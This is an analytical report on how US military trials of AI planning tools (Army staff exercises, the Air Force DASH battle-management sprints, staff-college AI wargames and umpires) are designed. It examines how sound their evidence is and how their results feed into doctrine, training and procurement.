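# How Results from Military AI Planning Trials Become Doctrine, Training and Purchases, and Who Oversees the Process

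## Military planning, the AI tools used in it, and how armed forces change their methods

In military planning, a commander and staff turn an order from a higher headquarters into instructions that their own units can carry out. A battalion, with several hundred soldiers, has a small staff of officers who cover intelligence, operations, supply and communications. A division commands several brigades, each with several battalions, and has a far bigger headquarters. The U.S. Army authorises more than 580 staff for some divisions, according to its paper on planning in large-scale combat operations (LSCO), *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026).

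At both levels, most of the work is reading, writing and arguing over maps. Officers search long orders for the tasks that concern them, draft estimates of what the enemy might do, and rewrite their work when the situation changes. Language models, which produce text in response to a prompt, can do some of this in minutes, and armed forces have begun testing them in working staffs. But a good result in one headquarters changes little elsewhere until the force writes the new method into its manuals, teaches it to its officers or buys the tool for everyone.

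### The seven steps of a plan

The US Army plans using the seven-step military decision-making process (MDMP). *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for staffs to apply critical and creative thinking along with doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force fights. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, covers the steps chapter by chapter. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a brigade orders one of its battalions to hold a bridge so that the rest of the brigade can cross the river behind it. The order arrives at six in the morning, and the battalion has to be in position by six the next day.

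In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff mainly works out how to divide the available time. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses no more than one third of it and leaves the rest to the units below. The battalion staff therefore has eight hours to produce a plan, and its companies have sixteen to make their own plans and move. The staff immediately sends the companies a short warning order so they can load fuel and ammunition while it plans.

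In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires. Some tasks are specified, such as holding a bridge and keeping it fit for heavy vehicles. Others are implied, such as checking the bridge for demolition charges and keeping refugees off the approach road. The staff also lists its constraints and assumptions. It might assume, for example, that the river has no ford within ten kilometres. If that is wrong, the enemy can go round the whole position. The step ends with a one-sentence statement of the mission and the commander's guidance on how to approach it.

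The next step is course of action development. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission. In one COA, two companies cross the river and dig in on the far bank, with a third in reserve on the near side. In another, the whole battalion stays on the near bank and covers the bridge with fire, with only a few scouts across the water. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a chart of that service's version of the process, lists five tests for a valid COA, which must be feasible, acceptable in cost, suited to the task, complete, and distinguishable from the others. A third plan that only swapped which company stayed in reserve would fail the last test. Staffs often violate the spirit of that test. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired major who taught the process, found that staffs habitually produced the plan their commander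 had already directed, plus two throwaway alternatives.

The fourth step, COA analysis, is the staff wargame, a quick check of each plan. Officers stand over a map and talk the plan through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with one of them (usually the intelligence officer) playing the enemy. In the first plan, for example, the two companies are dug in on the far bank. The enemy shells the bridge and attacks the northern company, and the commander calls for the reserve, which would have to cross the bridge under fire. So the staff changes the plan to have the reserve cross before dawn. Small Wars Journal's *Wargaming* lists the step's formal products as refined COAs, aids for the decisions the commander will face during the fight, and a synchronization matrix, which records how the units' actions fit together in time and space. The word "wargame" also covers much larger events,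 in which players spend days fighting an imagined war to study it.

Staffs also skimp on this step. The Army paper on division planning draws on observers from the Mission Command Training Program, who watch division staffs in exercises. In the daily routine they typically see, staffs go straight from developing the plan to choosing targets, without a wargame. Other staffs try to develop and analyse a COA in one meeting, but according to the paper, analysis needs a finished COA as its input.

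In COA comparison, the staff then compares the surviving plans using criteria it chose beforehand. The far-bank plan keeps enemy infantry away from the bridge but leaves two companies with a river at their backs. The near-bank plan is safer for the battalion but more likely to lose the use of the bridge. Calculation can't settle this choice, and in the sixth step, COA approval, the commander picks one plan and accepts its risk. In the seventh step, orders production, the staff writes up the chosen plan in a standard five-paragraph format and issues it to the companies.

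A larger headquarters plans continuously. The U.S. Army paper uses the example of the 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944, which within ten days passed through another division's lines, crossed the Douve River and attacked the port of Cherbourg. In a modern staff, one cell would have run the passage of lines while a second finished the orders for the river crossing and a third planned the attacks after that. The paper estimates that a properly staffed plans cell needs about two days to complete the planning process once, so a division at war is always working on several plans at the same time.

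Headquarters that command more than one service use the joint planning process instead. It differs mainly in scale, since it may produce a plan for a campaign lasting months, but its steps are nearly the same. In the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, staffs initiate planning, analyse the mission, develop courses of action, wargame them, compare them, get one approved and write the plan or order. A tool that helps with one process will therefore generally fit the other.

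### What AI does at each step

The Maven Smart System is one of two systems that account for much of the AI now in American military staffs. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven is the main AI platform for command and control in the Department of Defense (DOD), which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025. It also reports that Palantir built Maven and that the department's AI office, called the Super Intelligence Office since November 2026, runs it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the system combines sensor feeds and intelligence on one map, marks possible targets with image-recognition models and gives users assistants that run on language models.

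GenAI.mil is a web portal, open since December 2025, where service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial language models. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT. In September 2026, a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Graham (2026) reported a higher official count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

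Secrecy limits what a staff can do with the portal. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT version handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below secret. A real wartime order to hold a bridge would normally be classified. According to Harper, officials say they will also put the newest models on the secret and top-secret networks.

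Three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, give a detailed, step-by-step account of what the tools do in practice in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, one of the Army's large training centres. When the brigade received its mission, they fed the division's order into an AI tool, which pulled out specified and implied tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade issued a full warning order within an hour. For mission analysis, a second tool turned the documents into a structured draft, but officers still decided which tasks were essential and whether the assumptions held. In the river case, a model could find the instruction to keep the bridge intact on page forty of an order and suggest looking for a ford, but somebody would still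 have to go and look at the river.

The brigade deliberately kept AI out of developing courses of action (COAs). Its plans officer built the concepts by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and the captains call this the most important finding of the exercise. Others want to use AI for this step too. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible COAs. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield and got back proposed COAs. That scenario was illustrative, and neither source gives any measure of the plans' quality.

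The phrase "course of action" (COA) can mislead. When Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, speaks of Maven "coming up with a course of action", he is talking about striking a target that the system has just identified. Maven can rank the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user compares them on those figures. This is a much narrower kind of COA comparison than the battalion's choice between two banks of a river, where the criteria include soldiers' lives and have no common unit.

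A staff can use a model in its wargame either to generate questions or to play the enemy. At Fort Polk, a brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early, and took them into the meeting where the staff fitted the parts of the plan together. To have a model play the enemy, a staff gives it the enemy's strength, position and habits of fighting, describes the friendly move and asks for the reply. This appeals to small staffs because the intelligence officer who usually plays the enemy also has an estimate to finish. However, a fluent reply is not evidence that a real enemy would act that way.

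The captains report their largest gain in orders production. The plans officer talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes while other officers added detail. A tool transcribed the discussion, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of a brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three complete orders in the exercise, each in about twenty-three hours. The captains say this is much faster than most brigades manage, but they give no figures for a staff doing the same missions without the tools. They also list errors that officers caught in the drafts, including travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. An error of that size could lose the bridge for a reserve company that has to cross it before dawn.

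### Doctrine, education and purchases

If the captains are right and every brigade should work this way, the US Army has three means of making the change, and a different group controls each.

Doctrine is the first. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the detailed methods for particular tasks, are below it and change more often. The Army's manual for planning is Field Manual 5-0, written by the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Manuals can change slowly. The Army rescinded the old FM 5-0 in 2012 and did not use the number again until 2022, for a manual devoted to planning. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced the return. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is responsible for doctrine for operations that involve several services.

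The second is education. Officers return to school several times in a career, through a system of schools and staff colleges called professional military education (PME). Each service runs its own schools, but the chairman sets what they must all teach about joint operations. The Army's Command and General Staff College is at Fort Leavenworth, where the doctrine writers also work, and its War College is in Pennsylvania. For a skill like planning, training in units matters as much as schooling. Kuczynski notes that staffs do better at the big training centres when they have practised the process beforehand.

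Purchases are the third. In the textbook order, a service first approves a requirement, which states a capability it needs. It then sets up a program of record, a purchase with its own continuing budget line and assigned managers. The services do most of their own buying under policy from the department's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and Congress appropriates the money.

Maven has departed from the textbook order. Every combatant command (the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function) was already using it when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March 2026 that it become a program of record (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). Its users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, which officials link partly to the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel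 use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Doctrine, training and purchases don't work well without one another. If a brigade has the software but no doctrine for it, the staff makes up its own rules about who checks a draft order, the next brigade makes up different ones, and both sets are lost when the officers move to new posts. An instructor can teach a method properly only if the school has both an approved version of it and access to the tool. The people who write requirements need a description of how staffs will use the software, which is close to being doctrine, and the doctrine writers need units that have already used it. With AI, the buyers have gone first. The captains at Fort Polk already had their tools, and they end their article by asking the Army for the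 doctrine and training to go with them, including an eventual chapter on AI in FM 5-0 and AI governance as a core subject in the staff colleges.

Two documents issued at a level above all these owners now set the direction for all three routes. The first is the artificial intelligence strategy of the Department of War (2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 as a memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders and the combatant commanders. It directs the department to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven leading projects. One is GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support from campaign planning onwards.

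President Donald Trump signed the second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It covers the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the armed forces. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and sets policy under the headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

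## What makes a military AI trial an experiment

An experiment is a trial in which someone deliberately changes something and has a comparison for judging its effect. The captains at Fort Polk may well be right that AI tools made their brigade's staff faster, but no similar brigade did the same missions by hand, so some of the speed may have come from a good plans officer or a well-practised staff.

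Armed forces use the word "experiment" more loosely. Presenters at I/ITSEC, an American conference on military training and simulation, list three types that the DOD uses: hypothesis-testing, demonstration and discovery experiments. By definition, only hypothesis testing needs a comparison. In a discovery experiment, people try a new tool and change things as they go, and in a demonstration experiment, the organisers show an audience something they already believe works. So when an official calls a trial an experiment, readers still have to ask what, if anything, the organisers compared.

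### Demonstrations, exercises, wargames and tests

Suppose the Army wants to know whether a language model would help battalion staffs plan the defence of a bridge. The quickest thing to arrange is a demonstration, in which the vendor picks an order, prepares the data and runs the tool in front of an audience. If a sensible plan comes out, the audience learns the tool can do the job at least once under those conditions, but not how often it fails or whether a staff with a paper map would have done as well.

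The Army could instead give the tool to a battalion about to go to a training exercise. Exercises are good for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, such as the faulty travel times at Fort Polk, but they are a poor source of numbers because one battalion on one visit provides only one observation. Grossman (1995) studied this for the RAND Corporation at the National Training Center, the Army's desert training area in California, and concluded that trials there can give important qualitative insights, but that a single rotation (one unit's stay at the centre) limits the usefulness of the quantitative data.

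A wargame adds an opponent who wants the plan to fail. The enemy player might find the ford that the staff assumed it could ignore, which is useful to know whether a person or an AI wrote the plan. Bradford and Gellert, who have taken part in several Army experiments on future concepts, warn in the Army War College's online journal that a badly designed event can teach "precisely the wrong lessons". They ask for measurable questions, testable hypotheses and a well-resourced opposing force that adapts. But even a good wargame is weak evidence of what caused a result. If the players fight for the bridge twice, once with the tool and once without, they will make hundreds of different choices the second time, any of which could explain a different result.

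An operational test comes later, when there is a product to judge. Ordinary users operate it in realistic conditions, and people who did not build it decide whether it works well enough. The Army can learn from the result whether a battalion could rely on the tool, but not whether the tool works better than the old method unless the testers also run the old method.

For a proper experiment, the Army might take twenty battalion staffs, assign the tool to ten of them at random and give all twenty the same order. Outside officers would then score the plans without knowing which staffs had the tool. Few armies could spare twenty battalion staffs, so real experiments fall short of this design. They also often take place inside an exercise or a wargame, which becomes an experiment once its organisers build a comparison into it.

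### Four conditions for a valid experiment

Richard Kass, a psychologist, spent eighteen years with the US Army's testing command and seven as chief of analysis for a joint experimentation programme. His *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008) defines warfighting experimentation as exploring "the effects of manipulating proposed warfighting capabilities or conditions". The hypothesis is always that a unit will become more effective if it uses the new capability. A valid experiment gives enough evidence to decide whether that is true, and Kass sets four conditions for validity.

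He explains them with a two-day trial of sensors. A unit looks for fleeting targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new ones on the second. The organisers then compare the share of targets detected on each day.

Kass's first condition is the "ability to use the new capability". The new sensors have to work, and the operators have to know how to use them. Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new capability wasn't ready.

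The next requirement is the "ability to detect change". The number of targets detected varies with light, visibility and how hard the targets are to spot, and this variation can hide a real improvement. Organisers can reduce the variation by holding conditions steady, or they can run more trials.

Suppose that detections rise on the second day. The organisers now need the "ability to isolate the reason for change", which this trial doesn't give them. The operators had a day's practice at finding these targets and might have done better with the old sensors too. Kass calls this a learning effect. The organisers could detect it by using a control group or by having half the crews start with the new sensors.

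The last requirement is the "ability to relate the results to actual operations". This depends on realistic scenarios, ordinary units, stand-in equipment that resembles the real thing, and an enemy who reacts.

Slides from the Army Test and Evaluation Command reduce the first three conditions to questions: did A occur, did B occur, and was B due to A?

Kass argues that no single experiment can fully satisfy all four conditions because they conflict with each other. For example, tight control makes a cause easier to isolate but makes the trial less like a war. He therefore recommends a series of experiments in which the strengths of some make up for the weaknesses of others. He would also judge the early experiments less strictly, because at that stage he thinks it is better to let some false solutions through to a harder trial than to drop a good idea too soon.

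### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from consoles during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, the service divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and builds its trials around these. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the scheme, said, "We're not professional scientists, but we're trying to exercise the scientific method".

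*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official news release, describes a comparison built into the design of the first trial, in April. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. They then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with software that four companies and a military team had written during the event. Their task was to decide which actions against something on the screen were possible, permissible and desirable. With the software, average decision time fell seven-fold and the number of valid solutions tripled. The machines' error rate was about the same as the humans'.

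DASH 2, held in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again on a par with human performance. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, though the higher figure is an estimate rather than a measured result.

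Two months later, Major General Robert Claude gave a less tidy account of the same trial. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools produced ten courses of action (COAs) in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about sixteen minutes. However, some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and the faults were subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that a plan might include a weapon with an infrared sensor on a day when cloud would obstruct it. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables.

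Claude's account and the official one can both be true, since the human plans may have been just as faulty. The speed figures are harder to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the gain in DASH 2 at sixteen-fold. Claude's times imply a 120-fold gain for a batch of plans, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain in plans per second. The Air Force's public accounts don't define what Ohlund's team timed, so any of the three figures could appear in a briefing.

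In September, the tools in DASH 3 had to build whole COAs. A bomber's COA includes a route to the target and the refuelling, jamming and other support it needs on the way. This task is closer to producing Maven's strike options than to choosing between two banks of a river for a battalion. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

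### How far DASH meets the conditions

Ohlund himself gave most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The people and the tools received the same briefing pack of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. The company with the 97% tool had reworked the whole pack beforehand, normalising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative text so that its software could process them.

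Preparing the tool's data was legitimate, because Kass wants organisers to give a new capability a fair chance, and the tool clearly worked. But the software reached 97% with help from the people who prepared its data, and in a real operation somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the pack changed. The human planners often forgot or misremembered what they had read, and they might have done better than 48% with the pack in a cleaner form.

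Ohlund's team also made the task hard for the human participants on purpose. It put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and cyber operations and fell outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Breaking Defense points out that the scenario and data were unfamiliar to the software too, but this only partly offsets the participants' disadvantage. DefenseScoop describes companies in the series repeatedly testing their code on scenarios that resemble the baseline, with battle managers telling them what to fix. If DASH 3 followed the same pattern, the developers had days of practice at this kind of problem, much more than the participants had.

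The before-and-after design of DASH 1 has the same weakness as Kass's sensor trial. Practice alone is unlikely to have cut decision times seven-fold, but it could explain part of the gain, and nobody can say how large a part. Practice is less of a worry in DASH 3 if the scorers judged what the software produced on its own. But a commander couldn't learn from that score how well a crew plans with the software's help, which is how the Air Force would use it in war.

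The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is what people typically managed, so the comparison favours the tool. The tools' average score would be more informative, but the Air Force has not published it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who began as a sceptic but came to trust the tools more, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

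The trial included serving operators from three countries, which is a reason to expect its results to apply to real operations. But the tools ran on unclassified approximations of the real performance data, because getting new software approved for the classified networks might have taken months. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

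Ohlund sounds more confident in Warrior Maven's *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting Attack from 10 Minutes to 10 Seconds*, where he says of the 2025 trials that "all of the hypotheses" turned out to be true. The hypotheses he lists are questions about whether AI is ready, whether industry has tools that are ready or how much more work they need, and how good the AI is. These are sensible questions, but they aren't hypotheses in Kass's sense, because he names no result that would have proved them false.

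The Air Force has since run further trials, as Kass recommends. In May 2026 it linked tools for all three decisions into one sequence. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could do five or six with the tool. The same people had a week of practice in between, so this is almost exactly the learning effect Kass describes. Henley also describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who sat in front of the developers and told them what to change, so the people judging the tools had helped to shape them. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was continuing and that he could report only initial trends. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again describes baseline runs and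 runs with vendors' software, this time for a later DASH trial, but gives no figures for either.

Together, the trials are good evidence that software can generate many plausible options for a narrow problem within seconds if someone has put the data in order. That is about what early experiments should deliver. The trials don't yet show that a headquarters with such a tool makes better plans.

### What the percentages would mean for a staff

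A rough calculation shows how many bad options a checker might have to find. If the 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 were spread evenly over the 20 problems, each problem had 300 options. The Air Force has not published an accuracy figure for the two vendors involved, so this calculation uses scores from elsewhere in the series. Nine of the 300 options would be bad at 97%, the score of the best tool in DASH 3, and 90 would be bad at 70%, the score of the DASH 2 tool that needed a fix.

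Someone has to check the options for errors. If an officer spends one minute on each, checking all 300 takes five hours, and a minute seems short for catching an error as subtle as the wrong sensor for the weather. By Claude's figures, people produced three plans of their own in sixteen minutes.

Nobody would read all 300 options. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options, so a battle manager might look at only the top ten. If bad options are as common in the top ten as in the rest of the list, the chance that at least one of the ten is bad is about one in four at 97% accuracy and close to 100% at 70% accuracy. A good ranking would push the bad options down the list, so the quality of the ranking may matter more than the number of options. Human plans need checking too, because at 48%, a crew that offers three plans can expect only one or two to work.

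Generating COAs faster may save little planning time overall. Ohlund described the best machine recommendations as up to 90% faster, but Breaking Defense notes that generating COAs is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If all 13 steps take equally long and "90% faster" means a tenth of the time, the sequence shrinks from 13 units of time to 12.1, a saving of about 7%. Even a tool that generated COAs instantly would then save less than 8%.

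The steps surely aren't equally long. If generating plans took half of the total time, the same tool would save 45%. If the 13 steps were equally long, cutting the time for three of them by 90%, as in the sequence that the Air Force tried in May 2026, would save about 21%. Any time people spend checking the output reduces these savings. A claim about how much faster a headquarters would become therefore requires measuring the whole process, from the first report to the finished order.

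### The facts that would settle it

The public accounts of DASH 3 omit the sample size, and the number of crews may matter more than the number of plans. Suppose the scorers saw only 25 human plans and passed 12, or 48%. By ordinary statistics, the true rate could then lie anywhere between about 30% and 67%, all far below 97%. But if one crew made all 25 plans, the 48% describes only that crew on that day, and a better crew might have scored 80%.

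The scoring rule could change the result more. "Viable and tactically valid" might mean that a plan stays within physical and fuel limits, or that an experienced commander would be willing to order it. Software can easily do well by the first, looser standard because those limits are in the spreadsheets. The rule for counting options matters too. Three hundred options that differ only in which aircraft of the same type carries the weapon are one option, and the staff at the river would have rejected such copies because they are not distinguishable.

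The officers who judged the plans might also have been harsher on those they knew came from a machine, or kinder if they had spent two weeks helping to build the tool. Independent judges who did not know the source of each plan would remove both worries. If such judges had scored several crews against all the tools, using a rule written beforehand, and found a gap near 49 points, that would be strong evidence for the tools on this task.

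None of this would require the Air Force to reveal classified information, since it held the trials in an unclassified office with unclassified data. Secrecy is a greater obstacle for military planning systems in general. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) surveyed systems that several countries are building and found their technical maturity difficult to assess because of security restrictions and limited public disclosure.

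### The order to set criteria

The Pentagon's leaders have recognised at least part of the problem. In one sentence of the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to "establish criteria for robust experimentation with AI capabilities". He did not define "robust" or say whether the criteria should be public or when they were due.

Hegseth did set deadlines for other things in the same memorandum. He gave the AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks for what the Department of War calls model objectivity, and each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name an officer to lead AI integration. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he also gave the office 30 days to define measures of how fast it was deploying AI.

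Elsewhere in the memorandum, "experimentation" mostly means getting tools into use. Hegseth wants to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get the tools, give feedback within days and receive updates. By Kass's conditions, this is realistic but gives weak evidence about what the tool caused, because everyone has it and there is no comparison group. The AI office is also to measure usage and "mission impact", and these figures will be the main basis for deciding which efforts get more money. Usage is easy to count, but measuring impact requires some idea of what would have happened without the tool, which an experiment with a comparison group can provide.

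The memorandum also gives organisers a reason to add AI to events they were already planning, because exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a funding review. A commander can satisfy that rule by giving every staff in an exercise an AI tool, but a comparison needs some staffs to work without it.

Good criteria could be short. Requiring organisers to publish the number of crews, the scoring rule, the identity of the judges and the results of every tool would answer most of the open questions about DASH 3. As of early December 2026, the AI office does not appear to have published any criteria, and the organisers of each trial still choose what to report.

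## What trials in staff colleges and training centres have shown

A finding is a claim that the design of a trial can support. If one staff uses a language model and finishes its plan in two hours, the trial shows that a staff can do this, but not that other staffs would save as much time or produce plans as good. Modest findings can still be useful, because a single case is enough to show that something is possible or that a certain kind of error happens. But published accounts of AI planning trials often contain much broader claims. Several of these accounts come from the US Army's Command and General Staff College.

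### Fourteen students against two

Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial in which fourteen students at the college did mission analysis by hand and two others built AI agents to do it. Each agent was a language model with a role, written instructions and a set of documents. One drafted estimates for the whole staff, another covered the enemy and the terrain, a third combined their work into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth turned everything into slides.

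The 14 students took about 5 hours (5.5 by the article's own breakdown) and the pair took 2, which is about 70 person-hours against 4. However, the totals cover different work. The students' time includes half an hour of rehearsals, while the pair spent one hour setting up the agents and one hour generating products. The article says officers must check what the agents write, but its timings include no checking.

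The paper gave the AI brief 60% for equivalence to the human one, where 100% meant an exact match. The AI brief therefore can't score higher than the students' brief, and it loses marks for every difference, including improvements. If the students overlooked a ford near the bridge and the agents mentioned it, the agents would lose marks. The paper judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students' drafts, and this also lowers the AI's score. A score of 60% could therefore describe a poor brief or a good one that differs from the students'.

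The overall score rose from 60% to 90% when the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw, were excluded. The intelligence section, with its visuals included, scored only 30%. If all the visual slides scored that badly, they would make up about half of the brief, because 60 is halfway between 30 and 90. A commander deciding where to put companies around a bridge needs those maps and diagrams.

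Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Major Skyler Kepley, a student there, wrote the paper and mention no outside scorers. People who build or supervise a tool know what they meant it to produce. If the students' brief lists a risk and the agents' brief only hints at it, a builder may count the two as matching when an outsider would not. Weist and Kepley traced the AI brief's missing risk assessments to gaps in the agents' instructions. That helps with fixing the agents, but a commander who received the brief would still have had no risk assessment.

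The trial shows that two students using a model comparable to GPT-4.1 could draft much of the text of a mission analysis brief in two hours. Models at that level are now well behind the best available.

### An AI umpire

Weist, Kepley and another student, Major Braxton Musgrove, also used a model to umpire a staff wargame, according to *Accelerating Decision-Making* in Small Wars Journal. Each turn, the staff typed in friendly forces' actions, and the model decided the outcome using doctrine manuals, the operation order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities.

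In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion with 75% of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40%. The staff thought this was too good to be true. When they asked for the reasoning, the model's answer cited the full effect of air support and artillery, which the staff had assumed would do little. The authors then reran the turn with weaker support and got these figures for the battalion's remaining strength:

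| | Air support effective | Air support marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery effective | 75% | 70% |
| Artillery marginal | 65% | 55% |

This test shows that the model is consistent, meaning that its output moves in a sensible direction when the inputs change. The paper says the test proved "the AI's initial logic was sound", but the reruns can't test whether the output is accurate, meaning that it matches what would really happen. If the true figures were 45%, 40%, 35% and 25%, the model would have been 30 points too optimistic every time, and the table would show the same pattern. Testing accuracy would have required a result from outside the model.

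The exercise produced one real finding, which was that the staff had been making an assumption about fire support without noticing. Discovering such an assumption can help a staff even if the model's numbers are wrong.

The paper also reports only one run for each combination, so the gap between 75% and 70% might be chance. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much AI umpires vary. The study took 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident, kept the die rolls fixed and had two models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the difficulty of each action. When the same model ruled again on the same actions, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed if it had to start from a number in the rulebook, and 14% to 16% changed if it could set the difficulty freely. Each game had 42 actions, so an umpire that set the difficulty freely would reverse about six results per game on a second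 run.

Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled each other out. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, so even the more consistent umpire may be repeating the same errors.

The wording of the prompts affected the results at the staff college too. For the first course of action, the team listed every friendly action in detail, and the rulings consistently favoured the friendly side. For the second, they ran two agents side by side, giving one the detailed prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. They found the rulings from the short prompt far more realistic. They think too much detail restricts the model's reasoning. Another possibility is that a long list of friendly actions gives the model more reasons to rule for the friendly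 side. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026), a study of AI umpires in a tabletop role-playing game, found that a player's choice of words could sway the rulings.

The judgement that the short prompt was more realistic rests on the staff's sense of realism. The article calls this "gut check" the ultimate arbiter, but concludes that in the third turn the gut check was wrong and the model was right. It can't use the gut check as the standard in one case and overrule it in the other without some outside evidence.

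### Nine turns in three hours

The college had run a larger AI wargame in November 2025, with two staff groups of 16 officers planning a joint campaign in the Indo-Pacific. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), they completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. AI clearly sped up the game, but the gain per group may be smaller than the fivefold increase the article reports, because nine is the total for both groups.

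The article also equates the nine turns with 900 turns played by hand, because the model ran through many random outcomes within each one. But a wargame is mainly useful for the decisions made in it, and simulating a hundred outcomes of one decision doesn't add any more decisions.

The officers with AI also identified 40% more risks and branches, which are alternative plans in case events change. If a team working by hand found 10 in two turns, the AI-assisted officers would have found 14 in nine turns, which is far fewer per turn. Later turns probably produce fewer new ones, so this isn't necessarily a bad result. The article does not explain how the risks were counted or, apart from one example, whether the additional ones mattered. In that example, which clearly did matter, the model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base in the sixth turn that the supply planners had missed.

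The officers had to correct the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, and according to the article, earlier versions were unacceptably biased towards the friendly side. Together with the skewed rulings in Weist's trial, this is fairly good evidence that AI umpires can make the plan under test look better than it is. This error is dangerous because a staff runs the wargame to find out where its plan fails.

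At least three of the article's six authors were students in the two groups. They want AI wargaming to be the default in all the college's planning exercises. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* credits the exercise with "deeper doctrinal understanding", but checking that claim would require testing what students in both kinds of group had learned.

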